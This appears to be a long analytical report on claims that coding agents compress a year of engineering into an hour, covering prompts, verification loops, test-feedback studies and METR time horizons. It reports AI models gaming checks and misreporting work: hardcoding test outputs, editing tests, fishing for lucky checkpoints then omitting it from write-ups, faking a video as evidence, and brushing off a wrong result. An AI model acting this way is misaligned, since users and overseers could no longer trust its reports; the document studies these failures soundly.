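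People also can't describe some needs until they have something to react to. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how Weber built an exam-grading system with a coding assistant in three working days. Its report for students met the specification and passed its tests, but the specification had asked for checkboxes when students needed readable feedback. Two revisions of a few minutes each fixed this. Trying to write a perfect description beforehand would have taken more work than building the feature and looking at it.

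Evaluation, the work of judging whether each result was correct and useful, was the limit on progress in that project. This was true even though Weber was the developer, user and expert, and could judge everything herself. Dogan was in much the same position on her weekend. Weber and colleagues expect the gains to shrink when more people have to do the judging, as would happen with an orchestrator that many teams at Google had to share.

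The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had similar experiences. Sixteen of the 20 said they implemented things faster with agents, and none said they were slower. One said they could do in a day what used to take two to four weeks. But interviewees also said they spent more effort reviewing code and evaluating agents, and as much as before on gathering requirements, coordinating with other teams and deploying software. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," one said. These are impressions of their own work, but they fit the estimates in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) that coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent.

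Power was probably right that the bottleneck has moved. But in a large organisation, judging the results and agreeing on one seem to be bigger obstacles than describing the problem.

### Red tape and jobs

Dogan sounded closer to Graham in some of her other posts. About an hour before her fullest statement on 4 January, she wrote that it had been a long time since most developers in the industry "could just make things happen". She thought it was "a miracle that the whole thing isn't grinding to a halt", given so much complexity and red tape.

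She added that companies can't keep asking people to perform at 100 percent while they are "constantly fighting through conflict and dealing with contention". She said companies would have to remove the contention and "create new corners", or they would "end up removing people". She presumably meant that teams were competing over the same areas of work and needed separate ones. If so, her remedy was to reorganise the work. She did not suggest that a coding agent could do this for a company.

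She was talking about the whole industry, so we can't tell from these remarks how much of her own team's year went on red tape. She also attributed slow progress at Google to the inherent difficulty of serving many uses. Reorganisation would not entirely remove that difficulty.

Dogan also called the controversy over coding agents "just a symptom" and said the main issue was the state of the industry and the job market.

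Some of the evidence supports her. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several rounds of layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI, and found more ordinary causes, such as earlier overhiring and pressure from investors. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it, though some may have preferred not to admit it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers has kept growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. So "just a symptom" goes a little too far, since AI seems to be one reason software jobs have become harder to find.

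## Where the design came from

If Google's engineers spent most of the year looking for a good design, it matters a great deal whether Claude Code found the same design by itself. Dogan's remarks suggest different answers. Her remark of 4 January about prompting with the best surviving ideas suggests that the prompt contained the design. But in a reply the same day, which PPC Land quotes, she wrote that Claude Code "picked up the right design choices from a very minimal description", which suggests that it worked out the design itself.

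Dogan said that Claude Code gave her some good recommendations. Parts of the design may therefore have taken shape during the session, with the tool making suggestions and Dogan choosing which to accept.

The statements are consistent if the ideas and the pattern were different things. In the reply that Willison copied, Dogan said she was building on "some of the existing ideas". She could have mentioned a few of these in her prompt, such as saving each agent's progress, and left Claude Code to decide how the parts fitted together. She also said that the prompt contained nothing proprietary, so if the best surviving ideas were in it, they weren't Google secrets, and other engineers had probably had them too.

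Three explanations remain for why the prototype matched the pattern Dogan had in mind. Her description may have conveyed the design without her noticing. The pattern may have been common enough in public code and writing for the model to reproduce it. Or the model may have derived it from the requirements. More than one of these could be true, since a prompt can determine some design choices and leave others to the model.

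### What three paragraphs can carry

A description can contain no design instructions and still settle much of the design. Here is an invented example:

> Agents may run for days. Any machine can restart at any time. No agent may repeat an action that costs money. Operators must be able to see afterwards what each agent did.

The requirements don't include an event log, but a permanent record of finished steps is the obvious way to meet the last three. Someone new to the problem might have asked only for a system that runs many agents on several machines and collects their results. A tool could reasonably meet that request with a queue and workers that keep their progress in memory.

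A description of a problem is better when its writer knows which requirements matter, and Dogan had just spent 12 months finding that out. The wording of a prompt can also suggest a design. If her prompt used the word "orchestrator", it already implied a central component that directs the others. A request for "agents that cooperate" might have produced a group of equals passing messages.

Suppose the design consists of three yes-or-no choices: whether a central controller directs the agents, whether a permanent log records their progress, and whether only one component may change a session's state. That makes eight possible designs, so a random guess would match the one Dogan preferred one time in eight. If her wording determined the first two choices, a guess would match half the time. A real orchestrator involves many more choices, but the match Dogan reported may have concerned only the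 main ones.

It is unclear whether Dogan could have written the same three-paragraph prompt in January 2025. If she could have, her team's year of work added little to the prompt. If not, what Claude Code built in an hour depended on that work, even though she gave no design instructions.

However, a detailed prompt doesn't guarantee a good result. The programmer Ingravallo (2026) gave Cursor, an AI code editor, detailed instructions for a poker solver, a program that calculates how best to play a hand. Cursor was running Opus 4.5, which Dogan may also have used. The solver didn't work. He made the next four versions in plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before writing code, and they didn't work either. After each failure, people suggested that he could have prompted Cursor better.

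His complaint applies to successes too. If people credit the tool when a program works and blame the prompt when it doesn't, no result can count against the tool. To avoid this, someone has to decide before the test what a fair prompt would contain.

### Whether the pattern was already public

Many programmers were building orchestrators in public by January 2026, and the main parts were familiar from older distributed systems. A large training set of public code will include many similar programs. If most of them share an architecture, a model trained on that code is likely to produce the same architecture for anyone who asks for an orchestrator, even if they don't know what a good one looks like.

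In that case the tool did supply the design, much as a textbook would. The match with Dogan's preferred pattern would not be much of a coincidence, because engineers who face the same crashes and delays tend to arrive at similar solutions. Google's year would have gone partly into finding out which of several well-known solutions suited its needs, which would still have been useful work.

Another ambitious project, a C compiler written by AI, lends some support to this explanation. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and programmers have been documenting how to build one for decades. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a review of the project, which concluded that current AI systems "excel at assembling known techniques" but struggle with the more open-ended demands of production-quality software. The reviewer also asked where learning from public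 code ends and copying begins.

A familiar design can work as well as an original one, so this distinction hardly matters to someone who just needs an orchestrator. But it does affect the popular inference, because a tool that reproduces good known designs may be much less help with a problem nobody has solved.

The model may instead have compared several designs and chosen the one that best met Dogan's requirements. It is hard to tell from the session whether it did this or reproduced an existing design. Plenty of public writing explains why an event log is a good idea, so a model could give a sound argument for one in either case.

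### How to tell the explanations apart

Some fairly cheap experiments would help. The table gives the result one would expect if each explanation were the whole story.

| Experiment | The prompt carried the design | The pattern was common | The model worked it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the original prompt | It contains strong hints | It describes a standard problem | It gives requirements but few hints |
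| Remove the hints and run it again | The design often changes | The design stays the same | The design stays the same if the requirements do |
| Ask a novice to describe the same goal | The design often differs | The design is usually the same | The design depends on which requirements the novice includes |
| Change a requirement so that the usual pattern no longer fits | The design follows the wording | The usual pattern tends to persist | The design changes to fit |

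The simplest step would be to publish the prompt. Google might also have a project proposal from early 2025, written before the team had tried its options. Giving Claude Code that proposal would show how well it does without a year of hindsight in the prompt. This would be a fairer comparison than using a novice's description, because the same experts wrote the proposal.

Repeated runs would mainly rule out luck. If a tool chose at random among eight designs, the chance of getting Dogan's design five times in a row would be one in 32,768. But a tool could also repeat a design because the prompt strongly suggested it, or because that pattern dominates public code.

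Changing the requirements is the most informative experiment in the table. If each agent runs for only two seconds and loses little by restarting after a crash, a detailed event log would add overhead for little benefit, so a model that bases its design on the requirements should leave it out. Leaving it out still wouldn't be decisive evidence, because the model might be reproducing a system for short jobs from public code.

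Until someone runs such experiments, the most likely explanation is that the design came from both an informed prompt and a familiar pattern. Dogan's account is consistent with the model having worked out the architecture from scratch, but doesn't require it.

### Recognising a good design

Whoever supplied the design, it took Dogan's expertise to recognise it as good. Her advice that sceptics test coding agents in a field they know makes sense for this reason, since an outsider can see that a program runs, but an expert can also see whether its design choices will cause trouble later.

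People who know a field well can judge a result better, but they also write better prompts and correct mistakes sooner. So the test Dogan recommended gives a good idea of what the tool can do for an expert, but probably overestimates what it can do for everyone else.

Dogan also judged whether the output was "right" against a pattern she already considered ideal, while Google as a whole had no clear favorite among the competing designs. A colleague who preferred another design might have thought Claude Code had chosen badly.

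Over the same holidays, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built poker bots for six years during his PhD, ran a test much like the one Dogan suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in *Claude Codes*, a January 2026 blog post. Brown had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write an open-source solver for the river, the last betting round in poker, and made a second version with Claude Code. The tools let him work much faster, but he felt he couldn't fully trust them.

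As a check, Brown once asked Claude Code how much a player with $100 in the pot should expect to lose by always folding. The answer is $100, because a player who folds loses whatever they have put in, but the program gave $93. When Brown said this was strange, Claude Code replied that $93 was close to $100, so it was probably fine. It found the error only after he suggested looking at blockers, the cards a player holds, which the opponent therefore can't have. He thought few people who weren't experts on poker solvers could have built a working one with these tools.

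Brown was a beginner at another part of the project, the graphical interface. After a dozen attempts, neither tool had made the interface he asked for, and he couldn't tell whether what he wanted was possible. He had been able to name the likely cause when the solver produced a wrong number, but with the interface he could see that the result was wrong without knowing why.

He also asked both tools for new algorithms that would solve the river faster, and neither found one. Brown wasn't surprised, since he thought this would take a human expert several months of research. Optimising a known method went better. Codex produced a version six times as fast as Claude Code's, though still slower than what Brown thought he could write himself. Brown works for the company that makes Codex, but he criticised it almost as harshly as he did Claude Code.

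### Rebuilding one's own work

Another programmer, Gene Sobolev, told Dogan that he had worked on a system for three years and then reproduced it in a couple of hours. By itself, this sounds more dramatic than her story, because at 1,920 working hours a year it would make him nearly 3,000 times as fast.

Sobolev drew a different conclusion, writing that he could do it "only because I worked on it for 3 years" and that a new idea had taken him a few months to understand, according to PPC Land. So the hours replaced only the work of writing down what he already understood. He did not say how complete the new version was, and he may have left out parts of the old one that took a long time.

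Mowshowitz had less success rebuilding his own work. He tried to recreate Aikido, a handicapping system (a program for estimating the odds in sport) that he had made years earlier. Claude Code found and downloaded the data remarkably well and soon had something that "kind of worked", but then too many things went wrong. He said the underlying concepts were simple, but the details that made the system work were fiddly and often counterintuitive. He decided he needed to find the original program on an old computer and have Claude start from that.

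The difference may be that Sobolev could apparently still explain what mattered about his system, whereas much of what made Aikido work was in the old code and its data. Dogan was probably closer to Sobolev's position, since her team's experiments were recent and she wanted an architecture, which is easier to remember than hundreds of small adjustments.

### The same program in a newcomer's hands

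Suppose a good programmer in her first year at work receives exactly the program Dogan got. She has never built a distributed system, and she has to tell her manager whether the company should build its products on this one.

She can run the program and see that it works. She can read the code and see that a controller writes numbered entries to a log, but she may not know whether this is essential or one engineer's preference. If she asks Claude Code for alternatives, it will probably give her several, each with reasonable arguments. She then has to choose among designs, as Google did in 2025, but with less experience.

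She can still ask the tool how such systems usually fail. Its answer would very likely include crashes and duplicate payments, and she can have it write tests for those cases. She can also learn a great deal from it. Yuchen Jin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that AI turns junior engineers into senior ones dramatically fast and cuts the time new employees need to learn a large codebase from months to days.

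Jin may well be right about learning a codebase, where a newcomer can check the answers in the files. Advice about how a design will hold up in two years is harder to check. Brown's $93 is an example of what can go wrong, because a newcomer might have accepted the reassurance.

How much this matters depends on what she wants the program for. If she needs it for one afternoon's experiment, she can just use it and see whether it works. If thousands of customers will depend on it, her company would want someone with Dogan's experience to review it first. The review might take only an hour, but the reviewer would have spent years learning what to look for. *The Influentists* faults Dogan's first post for not mentioning this kind of expertise.

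### Reproducing and inventing

Brown made one informal attempt to get a new algorithm, using the tools of early 2026, and it failed. The research group Epoch AI has since run a more careful test of AI's ability to invent, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). AI agents tried to match a training method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

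The method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and is for improving a language model after its initial training. In the usual approach, the model attempts a problem, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model writes a program that crashes, a low score doesn't show which line was at fault. The new method, SDPO, makes use of the error message as well:

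1. The model writes a program, and the program fails with an error message.
2. The same model reads the message and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of the program, knowing what it now knows.
3. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so that it makes fewer such mistakes even without seeing a message.

The method learns faster than a standard alternative called GRPO on reasoning tasks, and the advantage grows with the size of the model. It can do worse with weaker models, because they don't learn well enough from the feedback.

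Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. The agents had to think of a new technique, build it, test it and keep improving it. They did not have to find SDPO itself, only something that beat a strong existing method by as much. Epoch AI expressed the results as a share of SDPO's gain:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

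With invented scores of 50 for the baseline and 70 for SDPO, an agent that reached 53 would have achieved 15 percent.

That was Sol's share. It was 35 percent by a more generous assessment, but Sol's technique made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from repeating almost identical runs until one did well by chance. The rest seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

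In their write-ups, both agents overstated how novel and useful their techniques were. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. A reader without the expertise to check the experiments could easily have believed that both agents had succeeded.

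Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Knowing the method helped, but the agents still had trouble implementing it.

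The newer models were also more capable in general, so their lead is only partly due to what they had read. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper removes that difference in capability because the model is the same.

The experiment makes it less likely that Claude Code invented its architecture in Dogan's hour. She used a model from 2025, older than any that Epoch AI tested, and it had far less time than the agents in the experiment. Those agents also had trouble with SDPO, a method they knew, which suggests that orchestrators are easier to reproduce, probably because there are so many public examples. Models can even rebuild some programs without seeing any of the code, as in the MirrorCode test that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 466*.

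But this was one experiment with one method, and it does not show that models can't invent. Fable 5 set a record for the fastest training of a small image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, although it also exploited loopholes in the task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have made most of their measured progress on tasks like this, where success is easy to verify. There is no comparable score for an orchestrator's architecture.

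Dogan's team may also have used only known techniques. It compared several designs to find out which would work best for Google. A test closer to that work would give a model a team's requirements and the options the team had at the start of such a year, then check whether the model picks the one the engineers would prefer at the end.

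## Boris Cherny's advice to let Claude check its own work

On the day Dogan posted about her orchestrator, Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, published a thread of 13 tips on how he uses the tool. The tip he considered most important was to give Claude a way to check its own work, which he said could make the final result two to three times as good.

Cherny's thread came before Dogan's post, though some readers may have taken it for a reply because press reports put the two side by side. The ID number of a post on X includes the time of posting, and the one in the address of Cherny's thread gives 19:59 UTC on 2 January. Dogan's post followed about four hours later, if the time PPC Land reported is in Central European Time. There is no sign that either post prompted the other.

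The advice matters here because a coding agent can run and correct a program many times in an hour, and the quality of the final program depends heavily on what the agent checks.

### How a verification loop works

In a verification loop, Claude Code handles any kind of check the way it handles failing tests. It writes some code, runs the check, reads the result and revises until it passes the check or gives up. The error message from a failed check often includes the line where the program stopped and the value it produced.

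Without a check, the agent stops when the work looks finished, and the user has to find the mistakes. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for Claude Code users says that in this case "you become the verification loop".

Cherny's checks range from running a single command or a test suite to having Claude use the app in a browser or phone simulator. According to InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator*, Claude tests each of his changes to the web version of Claude Code in a browser and keeps revising until the code works and the interface feels good. Whether an interface feels good is partly a matter of taste, so this check isn't purely pass or fail.

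Several other parts of his workflow support the loop. He usually starts in plan mode and revises the plan with Claude until he likes it, so both can later check the code against it. He then lets Claude edit files without asking for approval each time. He uses subagents, separate instances of Claude with their own context, for recurring jobs such as simplifying finished code and testing the app.

For long tasks, Cherny either asks Claude to have a background agent review the work at the end or uses a Stop hook, a script that the harness runs whenever Claude tries to finish. If the check fails, the harness sends Claude back to work. The hook runs even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to run the tests.

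InfoQ reports that Cherny still abandons 10 to 20 percent of his sessions because something unexpected happens. He runs 10 to 15 at once, so losing one or two doesn't set him back much.

### What Anthropic advises now

Anthropic has since built more of this checking into Claude Code. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes `/verify`, a saved set of instructions for Claude to build an application, run it and observe the effect of a change. Members of the Claude Code team run it after two other sets of instructions, one for finding bugs and one for simplifying the code. Users can also set a condition with `/goal`, and a separate evaluator then checks after every turn whether Claude has met it.

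A Stop hook can keep Claude from finishing, but after eight blocks in a row Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn, according to Anthropic. Users who return to a finished session therefore still have to look at the results of the check.

Anthropic published *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development lifecycle, in August 2026. In the accompanying lesson on feedback loops, Anthropic distinguishes the loop, which runs throughout a task, from a separate verifier that runs once the work appears to be done. The verifier starts with a fresh context and receives the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes, so it is less likely to accept the same mistaken assumption. It may still share some blind spots if it runs on the same model.

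A verifier can also be too critical. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needlessly complicated code. It advises having the reviewer report only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the check. For a bug fix, Anthropic recommends having Claude write a test that reproduces the bug, confirming that it fails for the expected reason, and saving it before Claude starts on the fix. A hook can then block edits to the test files. Anthropic calls such a test proof that the bug is gone, which is a little strong, because the fix may work only for the case in the test.

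### Two to three times the quality

Cherny gave no data for his factor of two to three and didn't say how he measured quality. InfoQ repeated the figure without adding evidence. At a conference in June 2026, Cherny also said that a team of Claude reviewers at Anthropic catches "pretty much every bug" in proposed changes, though a human still approves them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Like Wolff and Fung, he works for the company that sells Claude Code, and nobody can test either claim without knowing what he counted.

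The choice of measure makes a big difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has up to three independent tries at a task and gets it right 40 percent of the time on each. If the check is perfect, the agent delivers correct work unless all three tries fail:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

The agent succeeds on 78 percent of tasks instead of 40 percent, about twice as many. Failures fall from 60 percent to 22 percent, by a factor of 2.8. Either ratio would fit Cherny's claim.

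But if the agent starts out right 80 percent of the time, three tries bring it to 99.2 percent. That cuts failures to one twenty-fifth, though it yields only 1.24 times as many successes. An agent that is already right more than half the time can't double its success rate, so if quality means the share of correct results, a claim of two to three times the quality can't hold for every agent and task.

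Real checks also let some wrong work through. Suppose the check in the first example passes a fifth of it. Each try then has a 40 percent chance of being right and a 12 percent chance (0.6 × 0.2) of being wrong but approved. In the other 48 percent of cases, the check rejects the work and the agent tries again. Over three tries:

right = 0.40 × (1 + 0.48 + 0.48²) = 0.68

wrong but approved = 0.12 × (1 + 0.48 + 0.48²) = 0.21

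Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests to check whether an agent has solved it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports on an audit of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The last row of the table assumes a much milder version of this fault.

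| Check | Right and approved | Wrong but approved | Nothing approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one try, always accepted) | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Perfect | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Passes a fifth of wrong work | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Also rejects a quarter of right work | 57% | 23% | 20% |

With the check in the third row, the user gets approved work 89 percent of the time, but nearly a quarter of that work is wrong. More tries wouldn't lower this proportion, because each one adds right and wrong approvals in the same ratio. Only a better check, or an agent that is right more often, would lower it.

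The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but an agent in a loop can read why its last try failed. This should help it fix ordinary mistakes, but may not help if it has misunderstood the task. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared independent tries with informed ones by giving an agent four rounds on each of 55 problems from GitHub. In some runs the agent learned nothing about its previous attempt, and in others it saw the attempt, with or without a list of the tests that still failed. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the experiment was probably too small to detect a real effect.

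### Testing for the crash

The crash that made an orchestrator pay a supplier twice can become an automatic test:

1. Start a fake bank, a small program that accepts payments and counts them.
2. Give the orchestrator one bill to pay.
3. Stop the controller abruptly after the bank accepts the payment but before the controller logs it.
4. Start a replacement controller and let the task finish.
5. Check that the bank counted exactly one payment.

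An orchestrator that keeps its progress only in memory would fail this test, and so would one that has an event log but no payment ID. The agent would read an error such as "expected 1 payment, found 2" and probably add an ID. Once somebody has written the test, the agent can check for the fault in seconds.

A controller that never retries a payment would also pass the test, because the first payment went through. But if the crash came just before the payment, that controller would never pay the supplier. The agent needs a second test for that case, and preferably a program that stops the controller at thousands of random moments and checks the same rule each time.

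In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu argues for relying mainly on randomized tests of this kind. In Luu's experience, they usually find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms than a model asked to look for bugs. Luu spent a decade at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock. The company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year, though it didn't routinely review code.

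Testing with random crashes would still miss some faults. The fake bank may keep payment IDs forever, while a real one might discard them after a day. The first controller may have only lost its connection, leaving two controllers working on the same bill. The test also doesn't show how well the orchestrator handles fifty thousand agents. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop can't react to a hidden fault if the program passes every test the agent can see.

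So a lot depends on who thinks of the tests. Luu reports that people who care about testing consider the tests that models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. A compiler engineer Luu quotes thinks models are especially bad at "now, what if I do this" testing, which is how a person would think of the crash.

### How much feedback from tests helps

Running code and reading the result helps in some settings. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a small model's success rate on a set of short programming problems rose from 47 to 57 percent. In *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in telecom software, one model correctly diagnosed over 90 percent of the bugs but solved none in a single turn. With up to five turns it solved about 10 percent, a gain that can't be expressed as a multiple because it started from zero.

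The source of the tests seems to matter a great deal. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model ten rounds to solve programming problems, using either tests it wrote itself or the benchmark's own tests. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark | First round | Ten rounds, model's tests | Ten rounds, benchmark's tests |
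|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 33 | 33 | 64 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 25 | 72 | 72 |

The scores in the last column are inflated because the model could see the tests that decided them. The LeetCode result in the middle column is more impressive. The model solved nearly three times as many problems by checking its own work, so Cherny's factor is possible. But LeetCode problems typically come with sample inputs and outputs, which help a model write good tests. The other two benchmarks lack such examples, and the model's own tests helped little or not at all on them. Two other models that Menet and colleagues tried gained almost nothing from their own tests on any of the three benchmarks.

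They explain the pattern with a formula for the expected score after *T* rounds, which in simplified form is:

score ≈ best possible score − Δ − *c*/√*T*

The last term is what the model can still learn by running code, and it halves between the first round and the fourth. The loss Δ comes from ambiguity in the task description, and more rounds don't reduce it. Menet and colleagues consider the formula a stylised description rather than a guarantee. They estimate Δ at 31 percentage points for BigCodeBenchHard, about 5 for SWE-bench Verified and about zero for LeetCode. The SWE-bench Verified figure is presumably low because real bug reports contain a lot of useful detail. Dogan's three paragraphs probably left much more unspecified than a typical bug report does, so Claude Code's own tests could easily have checked for the wrong things unless she corrected them.

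Stronger models gain less in proportion because they start higher. In *ExecCritic* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 81.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified without tests and 85.7 percent with tests it had generated. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised its score only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4 percent. A smaller Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 61.2 to 57.3 percent with its own tests but rose to 65.3 percent with tests from GPT-5.6.

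A mistaken test can presumably lead an agent to break correct code, and mistaken tests are common. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct if it detected the original bug and passed once the official fix was applied. When models wrote tests without special guidance, only 13 percent were correct. A more elaborate method raised this to between 23 and 46 percent, and even these imperfect tests helped the agents solve more problems.

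Simply telling an agent to write tests may achieve little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They asked two models to write new test files and two others not to.

GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 problems with either prompt but produced 20 percent more text when it had to write tests. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and read about half as much text. None of the four models' results changed by a statistically significant amount. The agents could still run a project's existing tests and make quick checks, so the experiment suggests only that extra test files add little when an agent can already check its work in other ways.

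### Passing the tests and missing the purpose

A verification loop gives the agent a target, and the agent may hit the target without doing what the user wanted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly covered one feature each. Hidden tests then combined the same features as a real user would. The measure was:

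gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Near the top of the range, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size alone predicted it only loosely.

The most blatant case was a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored it in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

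Deliberate cheating was rare, though. A more typical database program handled each kind of query separately and passed every visible test, but it passed only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which is a misleading name for failures like this one. An orchestrator could easily fail the same way. It might resume correctly after a crash and wait correctly for a manager's approval, but lose the approval if it crashes while waiting.

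Adding visible tests for combinations of features helped in some cases, cutting the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. But on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made cheating easy in *EvilGenie*, for example by letting agents edit the test files. Both Claude Code and Codex cheated explicitly in some cases. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. This supports Anthropic's advice to have a separate verifier, at least for catching obvious cheating.

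Anthropic also advises users to ask Claude for evidence that the work is done, such as test output or a screenshot, instead of taking its word for it. But an agent's evidence can be false. Luu once asked Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug, and Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu tried this by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Luu now has several independent agents check each alleged bug, which substantially reduces false reports.

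Human reviewers also reject much of the code that passes tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of well-known Python projects review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. It adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

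Some of the rejected changes were only poor in style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

### Whether Dogan used such a loop

It is not known whether Claude Code tested Dogan's orchestrator during the hour or whether she asked it to. It may well have run some tests without being asked. Dogan may have used Opus 4.5, which wrote test files for 84 percent of the problems in the runs Chen and colleagues analysed, although its instructions only briefly suggested testing edge cases.

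Those files contained about 20 statements that printed a value for the model to read, and only about five that checked a condition automatically. Checks like these would probably have shown whether the orchestrator started its agents and collected their results. It is much less likely that they included stopping the controller between a payment and its log entry, unless Dogan thought to ask for it.

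## What measured tests and documented builds show

That leaves the fourth premise, that Dogan's case shows what coding agents do in general. Researchers have tested coding agents on hundreds of tasks with known or estimated human completion times, and some programmers have described in detail how agents wrote large programs for them. This evidence makes it more plausible that Claude Code built her toy version in an hour, but does little to support the idea that it did a year's work.

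### How METR measures time horizons

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that it can score.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
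3. The model attempts the same tasks with no time limit.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's results and finds the length at which its chance of success is 50 percent.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *k* were 0.6, a value invented for illustration, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 20 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

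Opus 4.5, which Dogan may have used, had the longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026. The day after her first post, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used the model's time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as an example. At the end of January, METR (2026) raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

That number is imprecise. METR's confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about 3 to 12 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

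*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so METR's evidence is more reliable on how fast models are improving than on exactly what a given model can do.

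### From one hour to 27

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, which measure task length in human working time, were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about 2,000 hours in a working year.

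| Model | Time horizon | A working year is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 375 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 167 |
| Best public models (November 2026) | up to 27 hours | 74 |

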